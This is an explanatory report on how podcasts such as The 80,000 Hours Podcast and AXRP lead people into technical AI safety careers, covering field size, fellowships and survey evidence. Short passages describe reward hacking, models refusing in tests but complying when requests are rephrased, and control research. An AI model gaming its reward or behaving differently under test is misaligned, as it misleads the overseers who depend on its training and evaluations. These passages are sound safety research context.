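# Podcasts as a route into technical AI safety careers

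## What is technical AI safety work, and how do people enter it?

Technical AI safety is research and engineering aimed at making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. The term excludes policy work, such as drafting laws or advising governments, which people in the area usually call AI governance. Most technical researchers have a background in computer science, mathematics or another quantitative subject. Some say a podcast helped them enter the field, such as a career advice show, a show where researchers explain their papers, or a general interview programme that hosted someone from the field. Listeners still face several hurdles before they can earn a living from the research, and a podcast can help with some of these far more than others.

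### What the researchers do

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places the work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical work means running experiments on existing AI models, which involves a lot of programming. Theoretical work, which offers fewer jobs, means proving theorems and building mathematical frameworks for systems that may not exist yet.

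Interpretability is one kind of empirical work. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs improve. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so even its makers cannot just look up why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers record what happens inside the network as it handles an input, look for patterns that match something a person can name, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as they predicted. One such study examined how AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learns chess.

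Other researchers build evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it will do. A model might be capable of planning a cyberattack but refuse every request to do so, or refuse in the test but comply when a user phrases the request differently. METR, a nonprofit that specialises in evaluations, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities.

A third group works on training methods. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the main model so that its answers score well. This method fails when people cannot tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Its proponents hope the judge will spot flaws more easily after an opponent points them out. Researchers in a related area, called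 control, assume that training may have failed and look for ways to stop an unsafe model from doing harm.

### Employers and the size of the field

People in technical AI safety work for AI companies, governments, nonprofits, start-ups and universities. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the largest technical groups have about 50 people at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR, 30 at Google DeepMind and 29 at Goodfire, an interpretability company. University groups are mostly smaller. All five named employers supplied mentors in 2026 to MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers.

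McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI safety work in September 2025, and about 500 were doing non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, respectively. For the 2025 estimate, McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many staff each one had. The technical list included 68 active organisations with 620 people.

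These figures are rough, with both undercounts and overcounts. One commenter who works on technical safety in academia objected that McAleese had counted people at organisations known for AI safety, and so had missed many who do the same work under another label, and McAleese agreed. A commenter at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute on the non-technical list, thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged on that list. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

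Another reason to suspect an undercount is that 80,000 Hours reported in a 2026 career review that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now hold full-time AI safety roles. BlueDot's alumni are unlikely to make up nine tenths of the field, so either the field is larger than 1,100 or BlueDot defines an AI safety role more broadly than McAleese does. Extrapolating McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year gives a technical count of about 750 by late 2026. Zurek (2026) was still asking for a reasonably reliable 2026 figure in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published work on hiring in the field. Whatever the exact number, the field is small enough that a podcast that moved 20 people into technical work would have made a visible difference.

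### From first hearing to a job

The first step is hearing about the problem, which takes little effort and is an obvious place for a podcast to matter. 80,000 Hours lists its own podcast among the public projects that are often someone's first introduction to AI safety. News coverage now introduces some people to the subject too. On September 9, 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to the risk over the following days. Someone who found the subject through a podcast in 2019 might not otherwise have heard of it for years, which is much less likely for a newcomer in 2026.

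Before people think AI safety is important enough to change jobs over, they need an argument for it and some time to consider the objections. A two- or three-hour interview has room for both, unlike a news item, so podcasts can probably help most at this step.

The newcomer then has to choose a line of work, and needs some idea of what different groups are trying to do and why. 80,000 Hours warns that researchers disagree strongly about which approaches will work, and that some consider certain approaches harmful. One way to get an overview is to look at the projects established researchers offer to supervise. After some months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short research posts in AI safety, Garg did this with the project lists of four programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026). A podcast on which researchers explain their own papers can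 serve a similar purpose, since guests can say why a problem seemed worth working on.

Skills are harder to get by listening. The basics are programming in Python, linear algebra, calculus, probability and deep learning (the training of large neural networks). Google DeepMind's safety team once gave a rough test for its research engineers, which was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, in a few weeks. The Alignment Research Center, which hires theorists, looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad mathematical knowledge and long thought about the alignment problem. Of all these requirements, only long thought about the alignment problem has much to do with podcasts. These tests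 date from 2023 or earlier, and employers may have changed them since. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) summed up conversations at a conference in Oxford with one person's suggestion: "Do things. Ideally with other people."

Most newcomers to research now go through a fellowship. MATS is the best documented. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and gave each fellow a mentor, a research manager, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. For empirical research, applicants went forward to the mentors based on a score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Formal credentials matter less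 than these odds suggest, since most of the programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) state that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Application windows are short, but listeners can at least learn from a podcast that a programme exists and when to apply.

The last step is getting a job, and MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Zurek doubts that the share is higher across fellowships generally and suspects that it is lower for short or remote ones. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, an earlier survey, reports that three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities (making models more powerful), two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the fellowship had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and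 21 a reference from their mentor. A podcast can teach a little research or technical skill but provides almost none of the other benefits.

Not everyone takes all of these steps or follows this order. A strong software engineer can sometimes apply directly for a research post, and 80,000 Hours has seen exceptional people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Most people who lead research projects have a PhD, and their route took much longer.

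### Whom the surveys ask

Much of the evidence on what brought people into the field comes from surveys of two wider groups, members of the effective altruism (EA) movement and people who work on global catastrophic risk (GCR). EA members try to find and do what helps others most. Many early AI safety researchers came through the movement, but its members also work on global poverty, animal welfare and other causes. GCR work aims to prevent worldwide disasters, including those from AI and engineered pandemics. The people who do it include policy staff, biologists, grantmakers and event organisers as well as technical researchers.

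Both groups overlap with technical AI safety, but neither contains all of it or consists mainly of it. If 30% of effective altruists named some influence, the figure among technical researchers could be 10% or 50%. Limiting a survey to AI safety does not solve this, because about 45% of that field is non-technical by McAleese's count. Even the alumni of a single fellowship are becoming more mixed. In autumn 2026, MATS (2026) added one track for biosecurity and another for people who want to found organisations or recruit for the field. An academic who works on neural network robustness and has no connection to effective altruism may be doing technical safety research but appear in none of these surveys.

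### What a survey answer can show

Suppose a physics student named Ines hears a long interview with an interpretability researcher. She reads the guest's papers, takes a course, wins a fellowship and two years later has a job in the field. In a survey about what influenced her career, she ticks "podcast". Her answer is an example of self-reported influence, which is honest and may be right.

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what Ines did and what she would have done without the podcast. If she would otherwise have gone into finance, the episode accounts for her whole career in safety. If a friend was about to invite her to a reading group on the same papers, the episode only brought her in four months early. Her survey answer is the same in both cases, so it can overstate the podcast's influence. It can also understate that influence if she has forgotten the episode and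 gives all the credit to the fellowship.

If 100 students like Ines each have a 20% chance of entering the field without the podcast and a 30% chance with it, and all of them listen, about 30 will enter. All 30 may truthfully say that the podcast influenced them, but about 20 would have entered anyway, so the podcast accounts for about 10 of the 30 careers. In general, the share of careers it accounts for is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where p₀ is the chance of entering without the podcast and p₁ is the chance with it.

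80,000 Hours applies a discount of this kind to BlueDot. If the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in the field only about 10% more likely to join it, they account for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends on it. The same career review cites a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Over 60% of them named a specific recruiting or training project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. That figure is self-reported and undiscounted, so the share whose path depended on such a project could be much smaller.

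Survivorship bias is a separate problem that arises when researchers question only the people who entered the field. Suppose 10,000 people heard the episode that Ines heard, and 30 of them now do safety research. A survey of the field can reach those 30, but it misses the listeners who lost interest, were rejected by every fellowship, or were put off the subject by the guest. It also leaves out the most important comparison, which is with similar students who never heard the episode. If 30 out of every 10,000 of those students also joined the field, the episode probably added nobody, even if the 30 listeners speak warmly of it.

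80,000 Hours acknowledges that people who do not get involved in AI safety are hard to survey, but thinks few give up on it after one bad impression. This is an informed guess from an organisation that recruits for the field. Even among people who did enter the field, those who succeeded are more likely to reply to surveys. The 2025 MATS alumni survey had 123 respondents, whom the MATS analysis describes as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. It recommends treating their answers as evidence about the upper bound of what the fellowship achieved.

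## Which podcasts lead towards the field, and what does each kind offer?

The kind of podcast a listener finds affects what she hears and what she does next. Hosts of career advice podcasts want to help listeners choose useful work, so they ask guests which problems matter most and what kinds of people could help. On researcher-interview podcasts, the host has read the guest's paper and asks about its method and results. General long-form interview shows cover history, economics, physics and many other subjects, so an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) may appear one week and a historian the next. Conversations on all of these shows often last two hours or more. A first-year student may be unable to follow a show that suits a working machine-learning engineer, and may give up within minutes.

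### The 80,000 Hours Podcast

The 80,000 Hours Podcast began in 2017. Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, had been interviewing people who worked on major global problems and turning their advice into articles for readers who wanted to enter the same fields. Writing the articles took so much work that he started publishing the recordings instead. Keiran Harris joined as producer after about 14 episodes, and by autumn 2026 the show had passed 250 numbered interviews.

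Wiblin told the students that he could spend about half an hour at the end of an interview on practical conclusions, such as which jobs would do the most good or which research topics were most urgent. He thought perhaps six people would want this part of a given episode. Donors fund the show, so it can risk boring everyone else, which a show funded by advertising could not. Some episodes are entirely career guidance, including one on how to become a machine learning engineer.

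Harris believed that most of the audience listened for entertainment, but said the show might still influence them slowly. Someone might listen for a couple of years with no plan to change jobs, then find that AI seems worth considering when they have to think about their career. Harris also said that a lot of people had changed careers directly because of the podcast, but he gave no number and did not say how many went into AI.

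Listeners need little background. In a May 2026 episode, Wiblin interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped invent modern AI and now runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer systems. 80,000 Hours' chapter list for the episode starts with Bengio's proposal in plain English, then covers how it differs from current models and how the training data would work.

Guests can read the questions in advance and strike out any they dislike, and afterwards they can cut anything they regret saying. Wiblin accepts that this makes the interviews soft, but he argues that guests speak more openly when they can remove a slip later, and that listeners learn more from hearing someone explain a view in full than from hearing them defend it. He still thinks powerful people should sometimes face tougher questions. The method is a drawback for anyone using the show to choose a career, because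 guests usually advocate for their own line of work and can delete awkward answers.

### Audience size and the move to video

The following figures come from 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025. The hours are estimates across all of the podcast's feeds, and the subscriber counts combine Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube.

| Year | Interviews released | Listening hours | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
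| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 |

Listening time nearly tripled in four years, partly because the team released nearly twice as many interviews. Listening time per new interview also rose, from about 5,400 hours in 2020 to 8,300 in 2024. This is a rough guide, since people also play old episodes.

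The 2024 total comes to less than four hours per subscriber, about one long episode or two ordinary ones. People who never subscribed accounted for some of those hours. Many subscribers must therefore hear very little of the show, so the subscriber count is a poor estimate of how many people have listened to a full argument about AI risk. The count had reached about 127,000 by November 2025.

In late 2024 the team began planning its interviews for video first. Listening on Spotify and Apple stayed mostly flat that year, and video accounted for the growth. In March 2025 the podcast beat its monthly record for engagement time by 43%, and in June it beat the March record by 59%. YouTube's share of engagement time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. At the rate of the first half of the year, total engagement time for 2025 would have been about 560,000 hours.

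The team itself doubts that an hour on YouTube is worth as much as an hour elsewhere, because viewers there may be less engaged. Engagement hours cannot settle the question, because thirty people who each watch five minutes of an interview add 2.5 hours to the total, the same as one person who hears the whole conversation. That one person probably matters more for recruitment, because they have heard the objections as well as the opening claim.

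These figures also exclude AI in Context, a separate YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours launched in July 2025. Its first long video, a 34-minute account of a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, drew more than three million views in a month. Aric Floyd presents the channel's videos, which are scripted explainers rather than long interviews.

More recent audience figures are vaguer. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, writes that the interviews reach tens of thousands of people and that listeners in government and at leading AI companies often tell the team they find them useful. One of the advertised jobs was to take on neglected projects, and the first example was evaluating the impact of episodes. So by August 2026 the organisation's evaluation of its episodes was not keeping up with their release.

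### The turn towards AI

80,000 Hours announced in early 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all intellectual tasks better than humans. It made producing more articles and episodes a major priority. It expected some of its followers to object because they thought AGI was further away or preferred its older approach of covering many causes.

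The podcast changed accordingly, and in November 2025 Michelle Hutchinson, who had moved from the advising team to run it, wrote in an update for 80,000 Hours that about 80% of episodes would be about AI for the foreseeable future. Its playlists for newcomers changed too. An earlier set of ten interviews, released as a separate feed, had one episode on AI, with the writer Brian Christian. The others covered subjects such as global poverty, factory farming, criminal justice and climate change, though the one on existential risks overlaps with AI. 80,000 Hours promoted a new set of ten in November 2026 as a crash course on AI. Subscribers can receive one episode a week by email, and the series ends with a list of projects that need people and an interview about moving into AI work.

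The team also grew. Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez had been the main hosts, and by August 2026 Qureshi and Tom Reed had brought the number to four. Qureshi (2026), in *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast*, describes studying mathematics and philosophy and then working in the water industry. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 put the podcast team at 10 staff once the new recruits had started, and announced experiments with short episodes in which a host explains a topic to the camera.

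By late 2026 the long interview was only one of several formats. Eight releases from November 2026 included three explainers of roughly half an hour or less, on the new US Congress, Chinese AI and a report about AI research at Anthropic. Only one was a new long interview by the show's own hosts, with a historian of China. The others were an edited set of lectures by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a repeat of a four-hour interview from 2025, an episode from another podcast, and an introduction to the crash course. All eight concerned AI, but most dealt wholly or partly with policy, so a rise in listening hours since 2025 does not mean an equal rise in hours about technical safety research.

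Several long-time listeners disliked the change. In the comments on Hutchinson's update, one said they had recommended the podcast to dozens of people when it covered many topics, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another found much of the non-technical discussion of AI repetitive, and a third thought the show now appealed mainly to people who already considered AI very important. Wiblin replied that he too had begun to worry that the show was narrow and repetitive, and that he would take the comments into account. He did not expect it to interest listeners like these as much as it once had, because the team now had a different idea of how the podcast could do good.

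These commenters read a forum for effective altruists, and the team may gain more new listeners than it loses old ones. But a personal recommendation is a likely way for a student with no interest in AI to find a three-hour podcast. If fewer people recommend the show to friends, some of those students will never hear it, even if the total audience grows.

The stated aims have widened too. Hutchinson hoped that episodes would influence what people do in their present jobs as well as where they choose to work. An advert for a producer, listed on the job site Jobijoba as *Podcast producer/content strategist*, treats helping people find influential career moves as part of a larger goal of getting the world safely through the arrival of AGI. A civil servant who hears an episode and changes a policy at work would count as a success under these aims but would not appear in figures on career changes.

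### AXRP and other researcher interviews

Daniel Filan launched AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve.) Filan was then a doctoral candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. His first three guests were also CHAI researchers, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021).

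In May 2026 the show's list had 58 interviews and four announcements, which is a little under one interview a month. Filan is the only host, and one or two people help with editing and transcripts. He wants listeners to get a sense of why a piece of research exists and how it might reduce existential risk from AI. Most guests are technical researchers, but they have also included a journalist who covers AI and several people who work on law or governance.

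A June 2025 interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind, for example, covers reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in training without doing what its designers wanted. When a system plans over many steps, this can be hard to spot, because an early move that looks harmless may set up a trick later. Lindner and colleagues proposed a method called MONA, which rewards each action according to whether a person thinks it is sensible and ignores its later results. The system therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick in advance.

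Filan spends the first six minutes on what MONA is and the next 17 on how it deals with reward hacking. He then spends 13 minutes on cases where it fails and 19 on how capable a system trained this way could be. In the rest of the conversation, he and Lindner compare MONA with other approaches and discuss follow-up work and further tests. The episode ends after an hour and 41 minutes with advice on how to follow Lindner's research.

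This was the shortest of seven episodes on Apple's list from March 2025 to January 2026, and the longest ran three hours and 22 minutes. Filan often starts with basics, but listeners need to know roughly how people train neural networks. In an episode on a new interpretability method, for instance, Filan and Lee Sharkey spend about eight minutes on how to choose hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. A student who has finished an introductory machine learning course could follow much of this, but someone who has only read news stories about AI would struggle.

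Most episodes close by telling listeners where to find the guest's work, and the notes link to the papers discussed. The natural next step is to read one of these papers, which is useful preparation for a fellowship application, but listeners have to find the fellowship themselves. Careers come up occasionally. In a 2025 episode, Peter Salib, a law professor, spent several minutes explaining how he had moved into research on AI risk. In June 2023, Filan invited listeners to fill in a short survey about their career stage to learn how to make the podcast more useful to them (AXRP, 2023).

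AXRP probably has a far smaller audience than The 80,000 Hours Podcast. Apple lists nine ratings for AXRP and 375 for The 80,000 Hours Podcast, though this is a crude comparison. Because the field is so small, a show with few listeners can still matter if those listeners are close to joining the field.

Other podcasts also interview alignment researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, started a series on AI alignment in 2018, hosted by Lucas Perry. Its podcast now mixes technical researchers with guests who work on policy, so it is less demanding than AXRP. The Cognitive Revolution, hosted by Nathan Labenz, is mainly for people who build or study AI, but in its episode *Your Biggest Lever*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd discussed AI careers on the day in May 2026 that his new career guide came out.

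### General interview shows

The Dwarkesh Podcast is probably the general show that people in AI safety mention most. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, interviews historians, economists and scientists as well as people who build AI. In 2023 his guests included Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human comparisons, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Lex Fridman, whose podcast ranges from science to politics and sport, interviewed CHAI's founder Stuart Russell in 2018 and Yudkowsky in 2023. One of Fridman's 2024 episodes, mainly with the head of Anthropic, runs more than five hours and includes a long segment with Chris Olah, who helped found modern interpretability research.

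Smaller shows have also hosted well-known researchers. The journalist behind The Most Interesting People I Know interviewed Bengio in autumn 2023 while reporting a magazine cover story on whether humanity could survive AI. He shared the recording in *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*.

A host who is not trying to bring people into AI safety has less reason to steer the conversation towards jobs. Listeners may hear why a guest fears advanced AI and how they spend their day, but nothing about courses or fellowships. However, these shows may reach people who would never look for a podcast on AI safety. A physicist who follows Fridman for the physics could hear Russell by accident, whereas hardly anyone comes across an AXRP episode on parameter decomposition that way.

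How much a listener needs to know to follow these shows depends more on the guest than on the host. Russell can explain the basic problem to someone who has never written a program. Patel's 2024 conversation with Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and Sholto Douglas, then at Google, moves quickly through how language models work internally and would suit many AXRP listeners.

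General shows can also become more focused on AI. A commenter on Hutchinson's update who wanted a replacement for the old 80,000 Hours interviews already considered the Dwarkesh Podcast very AI-focused. They found EconTalk, an economics podcast, shorter and less interesting than before, and Hear This Idea irregular and often narrow. This is one listener's taste, but it suggests that newcomers with broad interests have fewer long, wide-ranging shows to choose from than in 2020.

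Podcasts also share each other's episodes. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours shared an episode of NonZero in which Jeremie Harris, who runs the company Gladstone AI, criticised Coefficient Giving for its past reluctance to engage with Washington. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin shared the episode without payment and encouraged listeners who liked it to subscribe to NonZero.

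### Recruitment inside episodes

Some hosts recruit openly. About an hour and 50 minutes into the Bengio interview, Wiblin said that many people in the AI industry and philanthropy were listening, and asked whether Bengio wanted to pitch LawZero to them. 80,000 Hours titled this part of the transcript "Want to work with Yoshua Bengio?" Bengio asked for researchers and research engineers who cared enough about the mission to dedicate themselves to it, and for donors willing to back a different approach from the large companies' approach.

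Wiblin then asked what LawZero could do in the next year with more money and the best people. Bengio described a system for processing training data that labels each source by whether LawZero considers it verified, and a guardrail, which is a model that checks the output of another AI system. He said LawZero could build the guardrail quickly by adapting a model that anyone can download. An engineer could tell from this roughly what the first months in the job would involve, which is missing from many job adverts.

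The exchange took about three and a half minutes of an episode lasting more than two and a half hours. The episode notes linked to LawZero's vacancies, and Wiblin (2026), in a forum post about the interview, also pointed readers to grantmaking jobs at Coefficient Giving. Before the pitch, listeners had heard Bengio, who wanted to hire them, argue at length for LawZero's approach. Wiblin had raised the main doubts, including whether the work would arrive too late to matter, but no critic was there to respond to Bengio's answers, so anyone thinking of applying would benefit from reading a sceptic first.

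In his best-known appeal of this kind, AXRP's *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* (2024), Filan told listeners on 27 September that applications for the winter MATS programme would close on 6 October. He named five mentors who had already been on the podcast: Alex Turner, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger, Scott Emmons and Stephen Casper. Applicants could use those interviews to hear each mentor discuss research for an hour or more before deciding whom to work with. Filan disclosed that he worked for MATS and so was not neutral, and added that MATS was not paying him to advertise it.

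Nine days is enough time to fill in a form but not to learn machine learning, so the notice could help listeners who were nearly ready but did not know about the deadline or had not thought of applying. Someone who had only just become interested in the field would have had to wait for a later round.

By autumn 2026, The 80,000 Hours Podcast was devoting whole episodes to appeals for particular kinds of people. Max Nadeau, who works on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, came on to look for founders of new nonprofits. Coefficient Giving was offering between $200,000 and $2 million to teams that had no results yet, and up to $20 million to teams with early ones. In another episode, Wiblin urged staff at AI companies to reconsider whether their current roles were the best use of their time. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he called for investigators, campaigners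 and subject experts to put pressure on those companies from outside. These episodes offered little to a student like Ines, because founders and company employees usually have experience already and campaigning falls outside technical safety work.

In *How to get into AI safety in three months*, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours recommends a couple of dozen hours of basic reading and listening, and says podcasts can fit into a commute. At half an hour a day, the reading and listening would take about seven weeks. The adviser then suggests that people test their fit for the work, build side projects, meet people in the field and start applying.

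## How many people in the field say a podcast influenced them?

The best available estimate is about 9%, and it covers only The 80,000 Hours Podcast. It combines two results from a 2023 survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risk or seemed likely to, many of whom were not technical researchers. The survey's funder, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, had run a similar one in 2020. Podcasts were not the main subject of either survey, because the funder wanted to know whether its grants for recruiting and training had worked.

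### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose ran the first survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel, between September and November 2020. They wanted to know what had brought people into longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, mainly by preventing catastrophes. Many of the people they surveyed worked or planned to work on AI risk, biosecurity or growing the effective altruism movement. Advisers in fields such as technical AI safety recommended people whose careers looked especially valuable, most of whom had come to notice since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200 because the survey took about three hours. Of those invited, 217 (90%) replied.

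Few people refused, so the main risk of bias comes from who was invited. Open Philanthropy looked for people who knew effective altruism, or someone in the community, well enough not to find such detailed questions strange, so people with no ties to the movement were unlikely to be invited. Some of the advisers also worked for organisations that the respondents later rated.

Respondents first wrote down anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They picked the four most important items before seeing a list of 34 organisations, works and discussion groups connected with effective altruism. They then rated how much each item on the list had helped or hindered them. "Helped me a lot" scored ten points, "helped" three and "slightly helped" one, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Finally,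 they named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

Among the 34 listed influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, content such as books and blog posts 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%, depending on the counting method. Rose also worked out a split that included conversations with particular people, using only the answers about the four most important items. In that split, organisations received about 40%, specific people 30%, content 15% and groups 10%.

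Most of the credit for The 80,000 Hours Podcast was probably counted under organisations, not content, because 80,000 Hours was one of the organisations on the list and Open Philanthropy counted answers as different as "Finding 80K online" and "80k Coaching" towards it. The 20–30% for content is therefore neither an estimate for podcasts nor an upper limit. No influence received more than 10% of the points from the ratings, so 10% is an upper limit for this podcast, which is only one part of 80,000 Hours.

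Open Philanthropy also checked the open answers for important influences missing from its list. It found none connected with effective altruism that many people named. The closest was Wait But Why, a blog that had mattered to only a few respondents. If many respondents had credited another podcast about AI risk, Open Philanthropy should have found it in these answers.

Timing may explain why none did. Rose thinks most of the influences in the data took effect between 2015 and 2018. The 80,000 Hours Podcast started only in 2017, and AXRP started in December 2020, after the survey closed. On average, respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, so many of them could not have been introduced to those ideas by a podcast in this field.

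Rose also warns that the data are mainly success stories, so survivorship bias is a problem here too.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran its second survey in 2023. Asya, a grantmaker on the team that funds recruitment and training, later published counts out of 329 respondents. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and recruiting organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They again named four influences without prompting, this time the ones most important to their current career path. Asya's team sorted the answers by hand into categories that Asya describes as somewhat subjective. The table shows the four most common answers and a few rarer ones.

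| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong, an online forum | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |
| Cold Takes, a blog | 5 | 2% |

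No podcast has its own row, even in Asya's longer list. The smallest rows there are for influences that five people named, so a show that 20 people named would almost certainly have appeared. Very few respondents can have put AXRP, the Dwarkesh Podcast or Lex Fridman's show among their top four influences. Many more may have learned from these shows without naming them. Respondents could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity, so a podcast could easily come fifth behind a mentor, a friend, a degree and a university group.

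Newer influences also had less time to bring people into the field. Only six people named MATS, which had run its pilot not long before. Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky came out in the same year as the survey, too late to have started many careers. A survey in 2026 might find more people who credit general interview shows.

Asya published these results to persuade more people to work on recruitment and training. Asya's team was funding many of the projects that respondents named, so the team has a stake in the result. Some respondents may also have wanted to be generous to projects that share their funder.

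### From 45% to about 9%

In its November 2025 update on the podcast, 80,000 Hours reported that 45% of the people in the 2023 survey who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. It gave this figure as a reason to invest in the show, alongside a result from the EA Survey, which covers the wider effective altruism movement.

Of the 329 respondents, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours without prompting. If 45% applies to that group, it would be about 30 people, or 9% of all respondents.

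This calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same people, but they may not. The 20% had put 80,000 Hours among their four greatest influences, and the people it had "significantly influenced" may be a larger group. If 160 of the 329 had said in answer to a separate question that it significantly influenced them, 45% of them would be 72 people, or 22% of the sample. The estimate could also be too high. If the 66 people who named 80,000 Hours had mostly valued its advice calls, and only 30% of them cited the podcast, the result would be 20 people, or 6% of the sample.

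Even if the percentages match, the podcast itself may not have been a top-four influence for all 30 people. Someone might list 80,000 Hours and then explain that the career guide, an adviser and the podcast were each important. That person would count fully towards the 9%.

Answers also depend on whether respondents choose from a list. In 2020, Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents worked from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered without one. Local effective altruism groups ranked first or joint first without the list, but fourth or seventh with it. Open Philanthropy suspects that people who see an organisation's name sometimes answer whether they like it rather than whether it helped them. If respondents in 2023 ticked the podcast on a list of 80,000 Hours' services, the 45% may partly measure how much they enjoyed it, since someone who has listened for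 50 hours probably likes the show whether or not it affected their career. A list can also remind people of something that really did help, so the error could go in either direction.

In a random sample of 329 people, a result of 9% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Open Philanthropy did not choose its respondents at random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Technical researchers could differ from the sample as a whole. If half of the 30 people did technical work, about 15 technical researchers in the survey credit the podcast. Multiplying 9% by McAleese's estimate of 600 technical staff would give 54, but this assumes that an academic with no link to effective altruism is as likely to have listened as someone Open Philanthropy knew. That is unlikely, because 80,000 Hours grew out of the movement and found much of its early audience there. But the 9% leaves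 out every other podcast, some of which may have mattered more to engineers and academics.

### User surveys and case studies at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours was tracking career changes among its users well before it had a podcast. In an appendix to its 2018 review, it scored each change by how much good it might do and how likely the change would have been without its help. Someone who had taken a promising job in a priority field largely because of 80,000 Hours might score 100, while a score of 10 often meant a more junior step or a weaker case that 80,000 Hours had caused the change.

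80,000 Hours then asked people what had mattered most. Of 39 people with a score of 10 in 2018, 21 named its online research and 12 named its one-to-one advice. Of 13 people with a score of 100 in 2017 and 2018, only two named the research, while five named the advice and four named a conversation with someone in the community. Neither breakdown has a category for the podcast. Listeners might have been counted under online research, or might have credited an adviser they spoke to later.

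These figures also came early in the podcast's life. It grew from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers during 2018, and users started to mention it in the annual survey that November. 80,000 Hours had found that people typically took about a year after joining its newsletter to report any change of plan, and another two years to reach a score of 100. It also noted that almost none of the most valuable changes had happened without in-person contact with its staff or the wider community.

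One of the 2018 case studies credits the podcast. Habiba Islam had trained as a barrister, become a consultant and followed effective altruism from a distance for years. In 2018, 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Will MacAskill each encouraged her to apply for an administrative job supporting two research institutes at Oxford. She talked to 80,000 Hours, listened to the podcast, especially an episode with the philosopher Toby Ord, and decided she was happy to work on improving the long-run future. The podcast helped her decide about a specific job, but she had known MacAskill since 2011 and the job was not in technical research.

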